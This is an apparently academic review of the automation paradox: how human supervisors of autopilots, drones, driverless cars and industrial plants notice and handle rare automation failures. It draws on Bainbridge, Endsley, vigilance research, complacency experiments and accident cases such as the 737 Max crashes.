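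Endsley (2018), in *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction*, gives three reasons why people who supervise automation fall out of the loop. They stop looking at a system that never seems to fail, partly through complacency, which means checking automation less often than its real reliability warrants. Automation also changes the feedback they receive, sometimes by design and sometimes by accident. Finally, they process information passively when they only watch. An operator who is out of the loop is slow to detect a problem and then slow to work out what the system is doing.

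The U.S. Air Force accepted much of this in its 2015 report *Autonomous Horizons*, which lists lower situation awareness among the challenges of autonomy. It also lists decision aids that slow people's decisions, often without the hoped-for gain in accuracy.

Endsley's broadest statement is that the conundrum "will undermine performance and safety in many applications". In the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's news release *On the road to autonomy, remember the operator* (2016), this applies as long as the system needs human oversight and intervention to perform successfully. The statement could mean that safety will be lower than it would be with an alert supervisor, or lower than it was under manual control. Her argument supports the first meaning, but only the second would be a reason to prefer manual control.

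### Three claims of different strength

People who cite the automation paradox may have any of three claims in mind.

| Claim | What it asserts | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Human errors change in kind | Automation leaves people some tasks, or designers make errors |
| Middle | People handle rare failures worse than if they had been in control | People must still step in, and they monitor poorly or lack the skill, knowledge or current picture to respond |
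| Strong | Total harm from human error rises | Failures frequent, badly handled or severe enough to outweigh the errors that automation removed |

The weak claim, that automation moves some errors to the person who supervises it, is hard to deny. A pilot who types in an altitude instead of holding it by hand can no longer make a small error with the stick, but can type 12 instead of 120. Bainbridge mentions cases of people making the same types of error when setting up automatic equipment, without the quick feedback that lets manual operators correct themselves. None of this shows that people make more errors with automation.

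The middle claim holds if even one of Bainbridge's premises about the supervisor is true. A supervisor who notices the failure late will respond worse, and so will one who notices it at once but has forgotten what to do. However, the comparison has to involve the same failure, because as engineers fix the common faults, the remaining ones are likely to be unusual, and more people would mishandle those even if nobody's skill had faded.

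For the strong claim, let *M* be the number of harmful human errors under manual control per 100,000 hours, *r* the number that remain while the automation works, *q* the number of failures in which a person must step in, and *m* the fraction of those that the person mishandles. If all errors are equally harmful, the strong claim says that

*r* + *q* × *m* > *M*.

If *M* = 10 and *r* = 2, the mishandled failures must exceed 8. Automation that fails fewer than eight times in 100,000 hours therefore does less harm than manual control, even if the supervisor mishandles every failure (*m* = 1). So the strong claim can be false even if the conundrum is completely true.

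Figures in Endsley's own slides show how this works. Waymo's test cars went 1,244 miles per disengagement (a switch from automatic to manual driving) in 2015 and 5,596 in 2017. If, hypothetically, the backup drivers had mishandled 10% of these takeovers in 2015, they would have had to mishandle 45% in 2017 for the number of mishandled takeovers per mile to stay the same.

The strong claim could still hold if mishandled failures are severe enough. Slides from GSAW (2020), a workshop on satellite ground systems, repeat an observation from 1988 that automation has sometimes removed small errors while creating opportunities for large ones. If a mishandled failure does *k* times the harm of an ordinary error, the left side becomes *r* + *k* × *q* × *m*. With four failures, half of them mishandled, and *k* = 5, it comes to 12, and automation is worse. Designers' errors, if frequent or severe enough,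 could also make automation worse, even if the supervisor's performance didn't decline.

Bainbridge's paper contains no accident rates and no comparison of harm before and after automation. She says that automation "may expand rather than eliminate" problems with the operator, and concludes that automating does not necessarily remove the difficulties. These are careful statements of the weak and middle claims, so anyone who cites her for the strong claim needs other evidence.

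### Whether the ironies went away

Strauch, who investigated accidents for the NTSB, concluded in 2017 that the ironies Bainbridge identified were still unresolved. His evidence is a series of accidents that match her descriptions.

One of them happened in remote operation, when an oil pipeline burst near Marshall, Michigan, in 2010. Alarms sounded almost at once in the control centre in Edmonton, Canada, but the operators blamed them on column separation, a gap in the flow that can form where a pipeline rises and falls. The usual response is to raise the pressure, so they restarted the pumps twice, for almost an hour and a half in total, and pushed more oil out through the break. The supervisors they called in accepted the wrong diagnosis. After more than 17 hours, someone at the site told them what had happened. Over 800,000 gallons had escaped, and the clean-up cost more than a billion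 dollars.

This case supports Bainbridge's argument about operators' knowledge more than the one about vigilance, because the alarms worked and the operators responded. Their simulator training had become routine and had not prepared them for what happened. A person standing beside the pipe would have understood the problem at once, so distance may have mattered as much as automation.

The accident on the cruise ship Crown Princess fits her account of manual skill more closely. The ship's captain and staff captain had entered unsuitable settings into the navigation system and then left the bridge. The second mate saw the ship turning too sharply and switched to manual steering, as operators learn to do when a system behaves strangely. The manual steering set off a series of growing swings, until the ship heeled over by 24 degrees and 298 people were hurt. Human intervention made the emergency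 worse, but it also ended it when the captains ran back and steadied the ship.

Strauch also describes three airliner accidents, in 1984, 2009 and 2013, in which the pilots did not monitor their airspeed because they thought the automatic throttle was controlling it. Investigators had published their report on the first accident long before the other two happened. In the 2013 accident, at San Francisco, the throttle had changed to a mode that no longer held the speed. This was not a malfunction, and Boeing had not told its customers that it could happen.

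These cases show that Bainbridge's problems occur outside the laboratory, but Strauch chose them because they fit. They cannot show how often supervisors rescue a failing system or how many accidents the automation prevented. Strauch also reports that accidents in aviation, refineries and nuclear power had become less frequent. In 1983, two or three major air transport accidents a year were not uncommon in the United States; when he wrote, the latest fatal one involving a commercial jet was the San Francisco crash four years earlier. He credits better hardware and software, along with procedures, oversight and training. The decline is some evidence against the strong claim, but it can neither refute that claim nor prove Wisk's case, because too many other things changed.

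### Bainbridge's own remedies

Bainbridge recommended improving automation rather than going back to manual control. She wanted alarms for fast, rare events, and "alarms on alarms" if necessary. She also wanted automation to fail obviously. A controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until nobody can recover, as an autopilot might by steering harder against a failing engine, so it should also report unusual corrections. Where a person must follow the computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and a pace that the person can follow, even if they are less efficient.

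Her advice on takeovers depends on how fast the failure develops and whether the process can stop. If shutting down is simple and cheap, it should happen automatically. If a failure takes only seconds, the response must be automatic and reliable. If engineers cannot achieve that and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. For somewhat slower failures, operators can gain time with responses they have practised until they need little thought. A driverless car can often stop and a small drone can often land, so many remote systems require less of their supervisors than an airliner requires of its pilots.

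To preserve skill, she suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice where that was impractical. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. The airline in the San Francisco crash had instead required its pilots to use full automation as much as possible and discouraged even occasional manual flying.

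Some remedies bring back the original problem. A computer-generated display of the correct values helps only if the operator looks at it, and the computer itself may have failed. Adding artificial failures to keep people alert would teach them to distrust the system. In one study Bainbridge cites, computer help made performance worse because operators still made every decision themselves and then also had to check the computer. Training costs money, and her "final irony" is that the most successful systems may need the most training, because their operators get the least practice.

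### How the evidence could settle it

The three claims lead to different predictions.

| Kind of evidence | Prediction | Claim it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments with working automation | Fewer errors in the automated task, and new ones in setting up and supervising it | Weak |
| Simulator studies of failures | Supervisors notice later or respond worse than people who were controlling the same process | Middle |
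| Comparisons of reliable and unreliable automation | The more reliable it is, the worse people handle each failure | Middle, in Endsley's form |
| Studies of skill | Unused skills fade, and regular practice preserves them | Middle |
| Drone accident records | More of the remaining accidents involve planning, settings, software or a mishandled failure | Weak |
| The same records, as rates | Harm from human error per landing or flight hour rises with automation | Strong |
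| Driverless fleet records | Harm per mile from remote staff's and designers' errors exceeds that from human drivers' errors in the same conditions | Strong |

Supporters of automation can accept most of these predictions. They really disagree only about the rates.

Simulator studies may underestimate the problem. A volunteer who meets three failures in an afternoon has practised more recently than a supervisor who meets one in three years, and has more reason to expect another. If Endsley is right, the supervisor will handle a failure worse than the volunteer does.

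## The case that design matters more than the amount of automation

Suppose two power-line drones have the same autopilot and the same degree of automation, (0, 0, 0, 2). One engine on each is slowly losing power, and both autopilots hold the heading by moving the rudder a little further every minute. One ground station displays only the heading, which stays correct until the rudder reaches its limit and the drone goes out of control and crashes. The other also displays the rudder's position, so its pilot has time to see the trend and land.

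People who think design matters more than the amount of automation argue from cases like this that it is a mistake to ask whether more automation increases or reduces error. They can agree with Bainbridge that supervisors often cope badly with failures, but they deny that the amount of automation is the cause.

### Corrections that nobody sees

Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, blamed poor feedback for difficulties that other researchers attributed to "overautomation". In one of his examples, from 1985, the outer right engine of a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power. The autopilot compensated until it reached its limit, and by then the crew had no time to work out what was wrong. The aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet before the crew regained control.

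Information can be in plain view and still fail as feedback, as it did in another case where the crew were luckier. At 35,000 feet, the second officer noticed that fuel was dropping in a tank that was not supposed to be feeding the engines. The captain sent him to look at the wing, then saw that the control wheel had turned to the right. The autopilot had been steering against the weight imbalance from a massive leak, and neither pilot had noticed the wheel turning in front of them. Norman later took part in an informal re-enactment in a NASA simulator, where the second officer also missed the wheel's position despite having read the accident report.

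Norman's third case involved no automation. The captain of a commuter aircraft became incapacitated during an approach to Cape Cod in 1979. The first officer called out that they were too low and got no answer, but this captain rarely answered, so the silence did not alert the first officer, and the aircraft crashed. When United Airlines had captains feign incapacity in a simulator, a quarter of the simulated aircraft hit the ground.

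Norman also compares a captain who hands control to an autopilot with one who hands it to the first officer. Neither captain is now flying the plane. But a first officer struggling with a failing engine would probably say something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more", while the autopilot would make the same corrections without alerting the captain.

The Cape Cod crash shows that poor feedback can cause this kind of trouble without automation. The amount of automation may still matter, because Norman's explanation for the missing feedback suggests that automation makes poor feedback more common. An autopilot can fly the aircraft without informing anyone, so a designer who is asked for one can finish the job without providing feedback. Every further automated function then lacks feedback unless someone adds it. Norman thought that any competent programmer could make an autopilot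 report unusual corrections, as Bainbridge had recommended. But nobody knew how to do the same for problems that designers had not anticipated, or how to keep the crew informed without nagging them.

### Dividing the work between people and machines

Engineers often decide what to automate by asking whether a person or a machine does each task better. Paul Fitts proposed this method, now called function allocation, in 1951. Critics call the resulting lists MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, object that the method treats people and machines as interchangeable. They argue that automating one task changes the rest of the work and forces people to adapt their skills and routines, so designers should instead ask how to make people and machines "get along together".

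For example, a machine may well point the power-line drone's camera more accurately than a pilot, but a pilot who points it by hand also looks at each pylon and may notice a frayed cable or a new crane nearby. A list of tasks would show that the machine now points the camera, but not that nobody is looking at the pylons any more. Hollnagel and Dekker add that one part can generally replace another without side effects only if the parts don't interact.

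This is a good reason not to design from a list, but a weaker reason to stop comparing amounts of automation. Investigators can still count harmful errors per landing before and after a change, no matter how much the work differs.

### What the scales leave out

Jamieson and Skraaning, who study nuclear control rooms, extend the criticism to scales such as Sheridan and Verplank's. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they argue that a designer could use such a scale only if it predicted how people would perform. Those predictions would require large amounts of data on human performance under matching conditions, which researchers still did not have more than 65 years after Fitts called for such data. Jamieson and Skraaning do not expect finer scales to help either, because they think complex plants behave in ways that nobody can deduce from a general model.

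They also describe practitioners who tried the scales and gave them up. Several airlines started with policies that ranked cockpit automation in fixed levels, but dropped the ranking after finding that pilots select the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions independently, in combinations that don't fit a single order. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a software architect asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody said yes.

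The designers of a highly automated nuclear plant must also decide whether operators should deal with many separate automatic systems or with one that coordinates the rest, and whether one crew member should communicate with the automation or the whole crew should follow the exchange. Jamieson and Skraaning found no useful guidance on either question in research on levels of automation.

Practitioners do not all agree, since road vehicle engineers have adopted SAE International's levels of driving automation. But a scale can help people write regulations or contracts even if it does not predict human error.

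Shneiderman (2020) argues in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* that designers can aim for high levels of both automation and human control, rather than treating them as opposite ends of one scale. A drone could fly its whole route by itself and still let the pilot pause it, move a waypoint or send it home at any time. Another drone with an equally capable autopilot might accept no commands until it lands. If a definition of "degree of automation" combines how much the machine does with how little control the person has, it can't distinguish between these two aspects of the design.

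### When automation works as designed

If design is the problem, a system can cause an accident without anything in it breaking. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson classified the ways automation fails and tried to include such cases. They wanted researchers to test people on more realistic failures than the sudden, unexplained loss of an automatic function. They discuss the aviation examples below, among others, in a later reply to fifteen commentaries.

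| Category | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary automation failure | An isolated component or function fails | Ice on the instruments of Midwest Express 490 left it without reliable airspeed readings |
| Systemic automation failure | Parts of the system work badly together, or automation operates outside the conditions it was designed for | On Air Transat 236, a working automatic system masked the failure of a component |
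| Human-automation interaction breakdown | The design does not suit the people using it, for example because it has hidden modes | The automatic throttle in the 2013 San Francisco crash entered a mode the pilots did not expect |
| Human or organisational slip or misconception | People misuse or misunderstand the automation, often because of poor training, usability or policy | The crew of Eastern Air Lines 401 switched off an automatic function by accident |

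The main dispute is whether "failure" should cover automation that does what its designers intended in a situation they did not foresee. Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, say it should, and call this design-induced failure. One of their examples is the software involved in the two Boeing 737 Max crashes. It pushed the nose down for 8.5 seconds at a time whenever the autopilot was off, the flaps were fully retracted and a sensor indicated that the aircraft was close to a stall. In both crashes the sensor was wrong. A person watching its signal would have seen a stall warning throughout a normal climb and concluded that the sensor had failed, but the software checked only those three conditions.

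Boeing's revised software also requires the two sensors to agree and does not activate repeatedly during the same event. It still acts without asking the pilots, so its level of automation is much the same, but a single bad sensor should no longer trigger it. This is better evidence for the design view than the example of a hypothetical drone.

In *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (2024), Dekker and Woods call such automation literal-minded because it acts correctly for the situation in its model when the real situation is different. Skraaning and Jamieson complain that some designers define a system's boundaries narrowly so that they can say the automation "hasn't failed". Van Paassen and colleagues point out that what matters to the operator is whether the automation still does its job.

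Others doubt that "automation failure" is the right label. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, asks whether systemic failures should be attributed to the automation or to organisations that did not test for the situation. She warns that the label may influence where investigators look for blame. Mumaw (2024), in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures*, would focus on what the interface shows the crew, whether or not the automation has failed.

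The term can also be defined too broadly. Skraaning and Jamieson do not apply it to every unexpected action by the automation, because almost any bad outcome might then qualify and experimenters could not agree on what they were testing.

The argument that rare failures do little harm depends on *q*, the number of failures in which a person must step in, and so on how failure is defined. If *q* includes only broken components, it leaves out the San Francisco crash, where nothing had malfunctioned. To compare error rates, it therefore makes sense to count every time the automation's behaviour requires a person to intervene, whatever the cause.

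The categories have also drawn criticism. According to Skraaning and Jamieson's reply, the psychologist Shayne Loft saw no clear difference between hidden logic faults, which they call systemic, and hidden modes, which they call interaction breakdowns. Skraaning and Jamieson answered that designers usually create hidden modes on purpose and logic faults by accident. An operator facing an unexplained dive can't use that distinction, though it may help an engineer. Chiou suggests labels that can overlap. The Austin school bus event would need at least two, one for the assistant's answer and one for the design.

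Endsley objected that nobody had shown that people respond differently to the different categories. Skraaning and Jamieson accept this and say that they are testing systemic failures in a nuclear simulator. Few other experimenters have tested such failures. Kanaan and Donmez classified 93 failure events from research on automated driving and found that only two studies had used systemic failures.

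### How often design is a cause

Johnsen and Winge (2023) report in *Human Factors and safety in automated and remote operations* that poor design is a root cause in about half of cases. They searched for papers published between 2000 and 2022, sorted 80 by relevance, analysed the 25 most relevant and followed up their references. They also interviewed people in the oil and gas industry and read inspection reports, including one on alarm systems at 54 Norwegian installations, only one of which received no criticism.

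But the figure of one half comes mainly from a 2007 study of accidents in aviation and the nuclear industry, not from remote operations. A 2016 study of major accidents found design failure in around 60% of them, and a study of leaks on Norwegian offshore installations linked 30 to 40% of the leaks to design. Johnsen and Winge found no systematic review of safety in automation or remote operations, and no evidence that remote operations increase the risk of accidents.

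The figure, like the human-error share, depends on where investigators stop tracing causes, and one accident can count towards both "80% human error" and "50% poor design". It also can't show that design matters more than the amount of automation, because the design fault may have been a decision to automate too much or too little.

An accident at the Tosco Avon refinery illustrates the second possibility. Operators had to read some temperatures at panels in the plant, close to the danger, because they could not see them from the control room. One operator died and 46 people were injured. Displaying every temperature in the control room would have automated more of the information gathering and kept people further away.

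### Remedies that add to the problem

Even if design causes many accidents, Hollnagel and Dekker warn that redesign can make the problem worse, as can human factors specialists' other usual remedies of training, procedures and automation. Designers and managers plan for work as they imagine it, which always differs from the work people actually do. Procedures written for imagined work can make an unusual situation more dangerous if people follow them to the letter.

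Hollnagel and Dekker describe a design that made extra work for anaesthetic teams. The teams received a new system for monitoring patients during heart surgery, but its standard display did not let them follow rapid changes in blood pressure. Before each operation they went through a long series of steps to set up a usable screen, which they came to call the "normal" one. The system worked because the teams made up for its design, but doing so gave them a new task in which they could make errors.

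Telling people to be more careful also has limits. In the 2009 crash of Turkish Airlines 1951 near Amsterdam, the automatic throttle wrongly entered its landing mode and cut the power while the autopilot held the descent path, and the aircraft stalled. The captain was an instructor with almost 11,000 hours on the Boeing 737. Dekker (2023) criticises the manufacturer's advice after the crash, which in effect told crews to mistrust the automation, watch it more closely and intervene earlier. The advice did not change the design, so a single failure could still start the same sequence.

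These examples show that remedies can backfire, but not how often. They also count against any simple version of the view that design matters more than the amount of automation, because a designer who tries to improve feedback is also relying on an imagined picture of the supervisor's work.

### What degree of automation can still predict

The engineer David Kaber admits that the scales' predictions are imprecise, but he finds the scales handy and thinks researchers should not discard them without something better to offer designers. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that the lack of a replacement does not make an unreliable model safe to use.

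A better argument for focusing on the degree of automation is that it may predict average results even when design changes the result for a particular system. Many researchers expect a lumberjack effect, in which a higher degree of automation improves performance while the automation works and worsens it when the automation fails. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that laboratory evidence may support such predictions for simple work, but doubt that they apply to complex plants. Their own experiment in that setting, with licensed nuclear operators, found that the degree of automation had no significant effect on task performance.

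Engineers can also tell how automated a system is before it has an accident, but it is harder to judge whether its design is good. If people call a design bad only after it has contributed to a crash, the claim that bad design causes crashes is true by definition.

Some design improvements are themselves automation. An autopilot that analyses its own corrections and reports a likely engine fault has moved from (0, 0, 0, 2) to (0, 1, 0, 2), a higher degree of automation. Supporters of the design view also make claims about the amount of automation. Norman thought automation should be either less intelligent or more so, and later described it as most dangerous when it is "mostly there", because supervisors become complacent. Woods (2025) warns that more capable software does more damage when it goes wrong.

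Researchers could separate the effects of feedback and degree of automation by varying each independently. The table gives hypothetical results for the percentage of failures that supervisors mishandle.

| | Lower degree | Higher degree |
|---|---|---|
| Poor feedback | 20% | 50% |
| Good feedback, first possible result | 8% | 12% |
| Good feedback, second possible result | 12% | 8% |

Under either result, a designer of highly automated systems would gain far more from improving feedback than from automating less. But under the first result, more automation makes failures harder to handle however good the feedback is, so the amount of automation still predicts the direction of the effect. Only the second result, where good feedback reverses the effect, would make it a mistake to ask simply whether more automation increases or reduces error.

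If design matters more than the amount of automation, better feedback should help operators handle failures even when the amount of automation stays the same, and studies that measure only the amount should give inconsistent results across systems. Crashes should also cluster around particular design faults, such as those of the Predator drone's control station, and become rarer when engineers correct those faults without reducing automation. To test this fairly, researchers would have to rate each design before they know its accident record.

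## Whether supervisors notice failures and keep the skill to take over

The three views first disagree about how badly supervisors handle failures. A supervisor can mishandle a failure by missing it, or by noticing it and responding badly. If a power-line crew notices 80% of failures in time and responds well to 70% of those, it handles 56% properly and mishandles 44%. Even with an alarm that nobody could miss, the crew would still mishandle 30%. Noticing depends mostly on attention and responding mostly on skill, and researchers have usually studied them separately.

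### The vigilance decrement

People who watch for rare signals tend to detect fewer of them as time passes, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* reports that Norman Mackworth first studied it systematically during the Second World War, after seeing radar operators become less accurate over long watches. *Advances in vigilance research*, a September 2026 editorial by Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, calls the decline one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, but researchers still disagree about why it happens.

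In a typical experiment, a participant watches a long series of similar events and presses a key when an unusual one appears. The experimenter then compares the hit rate (the fraction of these signals detected) early and late in the session. The review *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* criticises the field for relying too much on hit rates and simple reaction times. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, explain that this is a problem because a hit rate can fall either when people become worse at telling signals from other events or when they become more reluctant to respond.

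Signal detection theory separates these two causes by also counting false alarms. Let *H* be the hit rate, *F* the false-alarm rate, and *z* the function that converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Sensitivity, the ability to tell signals from other events, is

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*).

The criterion is how much evidence a person wants before responding. For a drone pilot watching for engine faults among harmless flickers in a temperature reading, it is how much evidence of a fault the pilot wants before acting. One measure of the criterion is −*z*(*F*), where *F* is the false-alarm rate.

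| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 84% | 16% | 2 | 1 |
| An hour later, if the pilot has become more reluctant | 50% | 2% | 2 | 2 |
| An hour later, if the pilot has become less sensitive | 50% | 16% | 1 | 1 |

The pilot misses half the faults in both of the later cases. A clearer display should help a pilot who has become less able to tell real faults from other flickers. A pilot who can still tell them apart but has become reluctant to report faults, perhaps because so few of the flickers were real faults, may instead need a better idea of how often faults occur.

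It is hard to tell which of these happens, because many vigilance tasks are so easy that people give almost no false alarms even at the start. If they then become more reluctant to respond, their false-alarm rate can't fall and only their hit rate does, which looks like a loss of sensitivity. *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of research, describes a test by Thomson and colleagues in which people picked out words for four-legged creatures from words for ordinary objects. One group also saw words for creatures without four legs, which tempted them into more false alarms. The researchers compared responses to the targets with responses to these decoys and found that people had become more reluctant to respond over time but no less sensitive.

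Fraulini (2017), in *A critical examination of research theoretical underpinnings discussed in Thomson et al*, objected that a related argument by Thomson's group contradicted established work on signal detection and left out research on expectancy, workload and individual differences. Later evidence on sensitivity has mostly favoured Thomson's group. *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* compared several statistical models and found decisive evidence that people become more reluctant to report a signal and have more mental lapses, and decisive evidence against a loss of sensitivity. *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms of Vigilance* draws a similar conclusion from 553 people doing a different task.

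The supervisor misses the fault whatever the cause. If this explanation is right, a better picture on the screen will do little for a supervisor whose mind has wandered, but an alarm might help.

The decline may also begin sooner than the half hour that Bainbridge cited from Mackworth. *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously* (Sharpe, Horne and Blacker, 2026) cites a review of studies in military, healthcare, nuclear, air traffic control and lifeguarding settings, in which performance fell within 5 to 15 minutes. Many of the effects had a partial eta squared above 0.70. This measure leaves out variation that the analysis attributes to other factors, often including lasting differences between people, so it can be high even when time on task explains a small part of the total. Sharpe and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they take it to mean that time on task alone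 explains most of the variation in performance.

### When watching is one task among several

Supervisors usually have other tasks besides watching for failures. In the best-known experiments on this, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested 40 people on a simple flight simulation (*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*). *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) had earlier described the main experiment in more detail. Its participants were 24 adults aged 19 to 43.

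Each participant used a joystick to keep a moving target centred and switched pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at the right level. A computer did a third task, watching four meters for pointers that shifted from their normal position. When the computer detected such a malfunction, a red light came on and the computer corrected it within four seconds. When the computer missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had to notice the pointer and press a key. If the participant didn't respond within ten seconds, the malfunction corrected itself.

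Each ten-minute block contained sixteen malfunctions. For some participants the computer caught fourteen of them (87.5%) in every block, and for others it caught nine (56.25%), leaving two or seven for the person. For the rest, it alternated between these two rates from block to block. The experimenters told everyone to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel, but also that the automation was not completely reliable and that participants had to catch whatever it missed.

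People with constant automation and people with varying automation did not differ significantly in how many of the malfunctions missed by the automation they detected in the first block, but they did in all eleven later blocks. After the fourth block, people with varying automation were detecting more than 80%, while the detection rate of people with constant automation stayed low. When the experimenters switched off the automatic monitoring for the last twenty minutes, people who had worked with constant automation improved but still detected fewer malfunctions than the others.

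The number of failures cannot explain this difference. Automation that alternated between the two rates missed an average of 4.5 malfunctions per block, which is also the average of the two constant rates, two and seven. Detection also did not differ significantly between people whose automation always missed two malfunctions and people whose automation always missed seven. Parasuraman and colleagues proposed that people quickly form a fixed opinion of a machine that behaves consistently. Someone who sees the machine's performance vary has a reason to keep checking it.

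The poor detection in this experiment depended on both the automation's constant reliability and other work competing for attention. In a second experiment, the meters were the only task, and people detected failures very efficiently whether the automation's reliability was constant or varied. It is therefore unlikely that the meters were hard to read, since people could evidently see the malfunctions. Tedium is also an unlikely cause, because people should then have done worse with nothing else to do.

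A drone pilot who is also talking to air traffic control and studying pictures of pylons is in the same position as the people with three tasks. A supervisor with one quiet screen is more like the people with one task, but only loosely, because their meters malfunctioned sixteen times every ten minutes. At a real ground station, nothing might go wrong all week, so boredom could matter much more there than in the experiment.

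*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reviews evidence of complacency in both experts and novices, and concludes that simple practice does not overcome it.

### When checking less is sensible

Supervisors who rarely check a machine are complacent only if its actual reliability doesn't justify so few checks. Checking takes time and attention away from other work, so it makes sense to check a reliable machine less often.

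Suppose that a check costs *C*, that failures occur at a rate of *L* per hour, and that an unnoticed failure does harm *D* for every hour it lasts. A supervisor who checks every *T* hours will notice a failure after *T*/2 hours on average, so the expected cost per hour is

*C*/*T* + *L* × *D* × *T*/2.

This is lowest when *T* = √(2*C* / (*L* × *D*)). If failures become a hundred times rarer, the best interval between checks is ten times as long. For example, if a supervisor should check every 2 minutes when the machine fails once an hour, they should check every 20 minutes when it fails once in 100 hours.

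| | One failure per hour | One failure per 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Best interval between checks | 2 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Average delay before noticing a failure | 1 minute | 10 minutes |
| Total unnoticed failure time in 100 hours | 100 minutes | 10 minutes |

So even an ideal supervisor will notice each failure later as automation improves. This is much of what Endsley's conundrum predicts, but here it happens without complacency, and total harm falls. Slower detection with more reliable automation therefore isn't necessarily a human error. To show that it is, an experimenter has to know how often people should have been checking.

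The calculation assumes that harm grows steadily with delay. If an engine fault destroys the drone within ten seconds, no practical rate of checking is enough, and a supervisor who misses the fault was probably given an impossible job. Bainbridge wanted an automatic response for such cases.

Participants in the experiments of Parasuraman and colleagues may have missed malfunctions because they sensibly chose to check the meters less often. They were told to concentrate on the other tasks, and a missed malfunction went away by itself. But two findings count against this explanation. People making that choice should check more when the automation fails more often, yet detection was about as poor with seven failures per block as with two. They should also do better on the other tasks, but people whose automation had constant reliability did not do significantly better on the joystick or fuel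 tasks. With only 24 participants, a small gain could have gone undetected. The experiments also measured detection rather than where people looked, so nobody knows how often they checked.

Supervisors outside the laboratory face the added difficulty of not knowing *L*. If a drone has flown for 1,000 hours without a failure, its true failure rate could easily be one in 1,000 hours or one in 10,000. Even at three failures per 1,000 hours, there is a 5% chance of seeing none. A long quiet period is weaker evidence of reliability than it feels, and a software update can suddenly make it irrelevant. A supervisor who gradually stops checking may be responding sensibly to misleading experience.

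### Whether badly designed tasks create the problem

Some researchers doubt that the vigilance decrement is a weakness in people. Hancock (2013), in *In search of vigilance*, compares it to a disease caused by medical treatment. In the laboratory, an experimenter forces someone to stare at a dull display and then records a decline in attention as a failure. Hancock thinks the decline is better seen as an appropriate adjustment to bad circumstances, and that the display's designers are responsible for improving them. People also find long watches stressful partly because somebody else imposes the task. *On The Nature Of Vigilance* is more moderate, attributing the decline as much to such causes as to limits on what the observer can process.

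If Hancock is right, changing the job should change how well people monitor. One of his own experiments offers some support. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (Hancock, 2013), 12 pilots responded faster to unrelated instruments when they kept the final decision to release a weapon than when the computer did everything.

Sharpe and colleagues argue that attention may have a biological limit that no display or training can remove. They cite a test of ten thousand people in which even the age group with the best sustained attention got worse over time, and other work in which experienced meditators, who deliberately train their attention, eventually declined too. Caffeine and the stimulant modafinil reduce this decline but do not eliminate it, and motivation helps only modestly.

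This evidence makes it unlikely that people could watch indefinitely if they cared enough. Sharpe and colleagues acknowledge that it does not establish a fixed limit, and most of it comes from the kind of imposed task that Hancock objects to. They also cite a finding that accidents are twice as severe in jobs that require high vigilance. This is weak support, because employers presumably require vigilance in jobs where accidents are severe anyway. They accept that laboratory results do not always apply to real work, where experienced operators can sometimes compensate by knowing what to expect and when.

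Both sides would still blame the system before the tired operator, and neither would have a person watch passively for hours. They differ over what a better display could achieve. If Hancock is right, an engaging enough job could keep one person alert for a whole shift. If attention has a fixed limit, the crew needs short watches and regular rotation however good the screens are. Sharpe and colleagues note that the field has no agreed standard for how long anyone should monitor continuously.

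Even if experimenters do create the vigilance decrement, control rooms may create it too, because an employer who tells a supervisor to watch a screen until a set time imposes much the same conditions. Hancock's argument is therefore a reason to redesign the job, but not a reason to expect today's supervisors to do it well.

### Drivers who supervise their own cars

Much of the recent evidence on supervision comes from cars that steer and control their own speed but need a driver to watch the road at all times. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies with 1,482 participants, about half of them on real roads and half in simulators. Each study compared partly automated driving with manual driving.

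The table gives standardised mean changes, where 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. A negative number means more workload, more looking away or more side tasks with the automation on.

| Outcome | Change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mental workload | 0.039 | −0.076 to 0.154 |
| Looking away from the driving | −0.513 | −0.733 to −0.294 |
| Side tasks such as using a phone, all studies | −0.281 | −0.513 to −0.050 |
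| Side tasks, simulators only | −0.756 | −1.034 to −0.479 |
| Side tasks, real roads only | −0.109 | −0.288 to 0.071 |

The clearest result is that when the car was driving itself, drivers looked more at the instrument panel and at things beside the road, and less at the road ahead and the mirrors. Vasta and Biondi found no sign of publication bias in these results, although the effect varied a good deal between studies.

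The evidence on side tasks is weaker. The overall effect comes largely from three simulator samples, and on real roads the difference was not statistically significant. The side-task and workload results both showed signs of publication bias, so the published studies may exaggerate both effects.

Workload hardly changed, which doesn't fit the expectation that automation frees the driver's mind for watching, or a simple account in which supervisors have too little to do. However, the results differed by measure. When drivers had a side task in both conditions, they rated manual driving as clearly more demanding (0.578), while their reaction times suggested slightly more workload with the automation on (−0.132). Slow reactions are hard to interpret because overloaded and bored drivers may both respond slowly.

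These outcomes don't show whether drivers miss failures. Glancing at a billboard on an empty motorway may be a sensible response to a reliable machine, and a driver can look at the road without paying attention to it. Vasta and Biondi consider it plausible that drivers who look away more will respond more slowly to hazards, but they did not test this.

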